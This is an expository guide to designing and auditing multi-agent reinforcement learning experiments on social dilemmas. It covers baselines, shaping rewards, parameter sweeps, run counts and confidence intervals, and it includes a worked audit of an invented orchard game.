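The players' interests should really conflict, and the rewards alone may not show whether they do. In Externality Mushrooms, a Melting Pot game for five players, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 divided among the other players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that even a selfish agent does better by eating green, because it later shares in the green mushrooms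 that others eat. Agents that began learning in a full group ate red almost exclusively, because the benefit of green arrives many steps later. An observer would have thought they were being selfish and blamed a conflict of interest, but they had only failed to learn what was good for them.

In a dilemma, each additional cooperator should raise the group's total reward, but a Schelling diagram showed that the total in the mushroom game was highest with one defector. Designers can also make selfish agents share more and more of their rewards and see whether the group does better. In Commons Harvest, groups of seven recovered once each agent kept only about 29% of its own reward, while in the mushroom game sharing slightly lowered the total. Designers should repeat these checks for each group size, because in Commons Harvest groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training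 runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the field.

Hidden information should affect what an agent ought to do, and the agent should be able to get it only by remembering the past or watching others. Tessera and colleagues recommend the first condition for any game meant to test memory. Designers often accidentally leave agents another way to succeed. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent can explore many mazes just by following a wall. In *POPGym*, their set of single-player memory tests, agents without memory were competitive in some navigation tasks. Tessera and colleagues found that agents in MaBrax's robot tasks still earned a fair amount of reward on some robots when given no observations, not even the step number.

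The environment should offer several ways to cooperate and several ways to defect. If only one action can help the group, a habit of taking that action looks the same as cooperation. If there are several, an experimenter can block the one an agent usually takes and see whether it switches to another. For example, an agent that cleans a river from the left bank might move to the right bank when a wall blocks the left, or it might stop cleaning.

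Players should not be able to tell an agent's role from its appearance. Kopparapu and colleagues randomised the players' colours in each episode of Hidden Agenda, so colour could not be used to identify the impostor. A starting position or a habit of movement could still reveal it. To check, a designer can train a simple classifier on the opening steps of many episodes, before the impostor can attack. With one impostor among five players, the classifier should identify the impostor about 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

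Consequences must last long enough for reciprocity to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent can grab five extra apples now, but its partner will retaliate by reducing its harvest by a tenth of an apple on every later step. Without discounting, the agent gains from the grab if fewer than 50 steps remain. The discount factor γ used in training also matters. In an endless game with γ = 0.99, the future loss is equivalent to losing 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9 apples now, which is enough to deter the agent. With γ = 0.95, it is equivalent to losing only 1.9, so this kind of retaliation can't deter the agent however long the episode lasts.

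### Rules for the experiment

An agent's score means little without the scores of simpler agents trained in the same way.

| Baseline | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| Blind agent | Whether fixed habits are enough |
| Blind agent that knows the step number | Whether agents can memorise a timetable |
| Memoryless agent | Whether the current observation is enough |
| Agent with a complete record of the past | How much a perfect memory would be worth |
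| Short hand-written script | Whether a few rules would do as well |

A game is a poor test of memory if a memoryless agent scores about as well as one with the complete record. This follows the comparison that Tao and colleagues propose. Morad and colleagues also give one memoryless agent the step number, because some tasks that seem to need memory only require knowing the time.

Researchers should tune the baselines as carefully as their own method. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, changing one general training setting raised three methods' scores on a task from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a rival method. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues discuss both this sensitivity to settings and experimenter bias in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The two can combine when researchers stop tuning a baseline as soon as it loses.

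The test should use partners that the agents didn't meet in training and that the designers didn't use to adjust the game. It should also change some of the rules, since an agent may have memorised the consequences of its actions. How far the rules can change depends on the agents. *OpenSocialJax* describes training reinforcement learners to adapt to its changing rules as an open problem, so for those agents a different regrowth rate or a moved wall may be the most that is practical.

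Researchers should choose their behavioural measures, and the scenarios they will report, before they see the results. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of scenarios can change a comparison between algorithms in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the algorithm QMIX beat VDN across 14 StarCraft maps. When they kept only six of the maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN learned faster. Papers in this field normally use about six maps, so they recommend that each environment's designers fix a minimum set that everyone has to report.

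Before claiming that an agent has a mental state, such as trusting its partner or knowing what its partner believes, researchers should write down the simplest policy that would produce the same behaviour. They should then find a situation in which that policy would act differently from an agent that has the mental state.

### How a designer can build in the result

A shaping reward is an extra reward for an intermediate step, which helps agents start learning. It also makes the rewarded behaviour unsurprising. In Hidden Agenda, agents received shaping rewards for freezing and refuelling. The impostor received none for waiting until a crewmate was alone, so waiting is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. Correct votes had no shaping reward either, but the modified agents had a separate training signal for guessing roles, so their voting is a weaker example.

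Parameter sweeps are harder to notice. Kopparapu and colleagues tried two values for each of seven parameters, including the amount of fuel needed to win, the beam's recharge time and several shaping rewards. They ran each with a single seed and looked for values that balanced the two sides and produced the most diverse strategies. The paper's main finding is that agents learned diverse strategies, but diversity was also one of the criteria for choosing the values.

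Each kind of agent was trained ten times at the chosen settings, so the diversity wasn't a fluke of one run. But the result shows only that some version of the game can end in several ways, not that hidden-role games usually do.

Seven settings with two values each allow up to 128 combinations. Suppose a striking behaviour appears by chance in 2% of runs, whatever the settings. A researcher who runs each of the 128 combinations once has a 92% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and could easily believe that the settings in that run caused it.

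Researchers should report every setting they tried and why they chose the final one. It's safest to choose settings by a criterion unrelated to the behaviour of interest, such as whether agents learn to collect fuel at all, and then to train new runs with new seeds. Researchers can also remove each shaping reward and retrain. If the agents then learn nothing, fading the reward out during training may be a better test.

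### How many runs are enough

In Hidden Agenda, the crew learned to win by voting in 3 of the 10 runs with modified agents. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of this outcome is about 7% to 65%, so ten runs are too few to show whether it is unusual or the most common outcome.

| Runs with the outcome | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
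| 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

With only three runs, an outcome that occurs 30% of the time would not appear at all about a third of the time.

Estimating an average score usually takes fewer runs. *CRAX* trained each of its baselines with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and narrowed little after that. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn. Social games may resemble these hard tasks, since their runs can also end quite differently.

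Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative agents and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They propose a protocol with 10 training runs, 32 test episodes at regular points in training, 95% confidence intervals, and published raw data. To summarise results across tasks, they use methods that Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). One is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

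The interquartile mean makes sense for ranking algorithms, because a few extreme results can't distort the ranking, but it is a poor summary of social outcomes. If the agents in two runs out of ten fought and earned the lowest scores, the interquartile mean would leave out both runs. Gorsane and colleagues say they considered only cooperative games, where a single return describes the whole team. With mixed incentives, researchers should instead report how many runs ended in each way and what each player earned.

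Standard deviations can mislead too. Suppose seven groups earn 20 apples each and three earn none. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the usual range of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 4 to 24. That range excludes all three failures, and no group earned anything near the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when they trained 100 agents on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, 30% of the runs failed, and those runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

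Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and highlighting the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With ten or twenty runs, a researcher can plot every learning curve.

These numbers are all counts of training runs. Agents that trained together count as one run because they have adapted to one another. A thousand test episodes with the same trained agents also count as one run.

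### An audit of a small harvesting game

The numbers in this example are invented. Three agents share an orchard with two groves for 600 steps. Each earns 1 per apple and sees only the grove it is in. Apples grow back only where some remain. An agent can show restraint by leaving apples or moving to the other grove, and it can be greedy by stripping a grove or driving others out with a beam. Colours change at random between episodes.

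To test whether agents reciprocate, the researchers decide before training to measure how often an agent leaves apples behind when it visits a grove with a partner. They count a run as reciprocal if this rate is at least 20 percentage points higher with partners who left apples earlier than with partners who didn't.

The conflict of interest comes first. Restrained agents are trained on a shared reward and greedy agents on their own rewards, and then the two kinds are mixed.

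| Other players who are restrained | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of a restrained player | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Return of a greedy player | 16 | 27 | 36 |

A player always earns more by being greedy, but three restrained players earn 30 each, while three greedy players earn 16 each. The group's total rises from 48 with no restrained players to 68 with one, 80 with two and 90 with three. An agent alone in the orchard keeps both groves alive, so the agents can learn restraint.

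Next come the baselines, each trained on its own reward with the same varied set of partners.

| Agent | Return in the first version | Return in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, but knows the step number | 9 | 9 |
| Memoryless | 23 | 17 |
| With memory | 24 | 24 |
| With a complete record of who picked what | 25 | 27 |

In the first version of the environment, memory barely helps the agents. The researchers find that this is because each agent carries a visible basket, so one look shows who has been greedy. They hide the baskets and train every agent again, and now memory helps. Because agents that see less may learn different policies, they also repeat the check for a conflict of interest. The order of the payoffs stays the same.

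The researchers then train 20 new groups and test an agent from each with scripted partners it has never met. By their measure, 14 of the 20 runs are reciprocal. But a greedy partner also leaves fewer apples in the grove, so an agent that always eats its fill and walks away would look reciprocal even if it ignored its partner. To rule this out, the researchers reset the grove to the same number of apples before each measured visit, while the agent is elsewhere. Only 6 of the 14 runs still count as reciprocal. In the other 8, the agents had been responding to the number of apples. When apples regrow at half the normal speed, 5 of the 6 still qualify.

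These agents respond to what a partner did. To test whether they also consider what it knew, the researchers script a partner that takes the last apples in a grove while a screen stops it from seeing that they are the last. An agent that only counts what its partner takes will treat this partner like any other greedy one, but an agent that represents what its partner could see might excuse it. As a control, the researchers also put the screen where it hides nothing. In the 6 runs, the agents later leave apples for the partner on 31% of visits when the screen blocked its view and 30% when it did not, so there is no sign that they considered what the partner could see.

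The researchers can report that agents reciprocated in 6 of 20 runs, with a confidence interval of 12% to 54%, and that 5 of those 6 runs passed the test with slower regrowth. Without the audit, they might have reported that agents learned to trust one another in 14 of the 20.

### Realism and control

A small game like this is easy to check but leaves out much of what makes social life difficult. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) simplified Commons Harvest even further, to two agents on an eight-by-eight grid with one tree and 16 apples, where both agents see everything. They sought rewards that would help a group recover from a shock such as a sudden loss of apples.

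They recorded 500 episodes of random play with such a shock and ranked them by how well the group withstood it. They then inferred reward functions that favour the higher-ranked episodes. After trying 27 versions, they chose one that combined the inferred reward with ordinary rewards for eating apples. In a test with three disruptions, including one in which an agent moved at random for a while, the trained agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes.

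The simplifications made this analysis much easier to do and understand. The ranking compares disrupted episodes with undisrupted ones and relies on knowing the full state of the orchard. The inferred reward has only six features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest apple, so readers can see what it encourages. Maps of where the agents went show one agent ranging widely while the other stayed near the right-hand edge.

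Because both agents see the whole orchard, however, the experiment can't test whether an agent works out what its partner has seen, or whether it informs or misleads its partner about the apples. Each policy uses only the current state, so an agent can't respond to a partner's earlier greedy harvesting unless the effects are still visible. Having only two agents also rules out coalitions, gossip and punishment by third parties. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose full visibility deliberately and list partial observability as future work. These questions are outside the study's aim, but they matter most for social cognition.

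Even a simple game needs the usual checks. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues treat eating the last apple as a sign of selfishness, but an agent can also do it through incompetence. In a larger version of their game with four agents, randomly moving agents ate the last apple in all 50 episodes, compared with 25 for agents trained with ordinary rewards and 6 for those trained with the new rewards. Training one agent alone would help show how much of the depletion comes from competition.

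They also describe the agents' division of space as emergent, although the inferred reward depends partly on where both agents are in relation to the apples. The new reward was the best of 27, while the only adjustment they report for the rival method, QMIX, was a higher reward for eating an apple. They guarded against part of this problem by testing the chosen reward with disruptions that hadn't been used to select it. Their significance tests compare 500 test episodes per method, which measures precisely how particular trained agents behave but not how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

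Realistic worlds have the advantage that they can surprise their designers. The discovery that agents can ride boxes, for example, required a game with boxes. But realism usually means fewer runs. Morad and colleagues note that learning from pixels takes about ten times as long as learning from a compact description of the state. A budget that allows 100 runs of a simple game might therefore allow only 10 runs of a richer one, and the confidence interval around an outcome seen in 30% of runs would widen from 21–40% to 7–65%.

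A sensible approach is to look for interesting behaviour in rich worlds and test explanations for it in small ones, adding complications one at a time. In the two-agent orchard, researchers could first restrict each agent's view to a few squares, then give the agents memory, then add a third agent. If reciprocity appeared only once the agents had memory, researchers would have good reason to think it depended on remembering what a partner had done.
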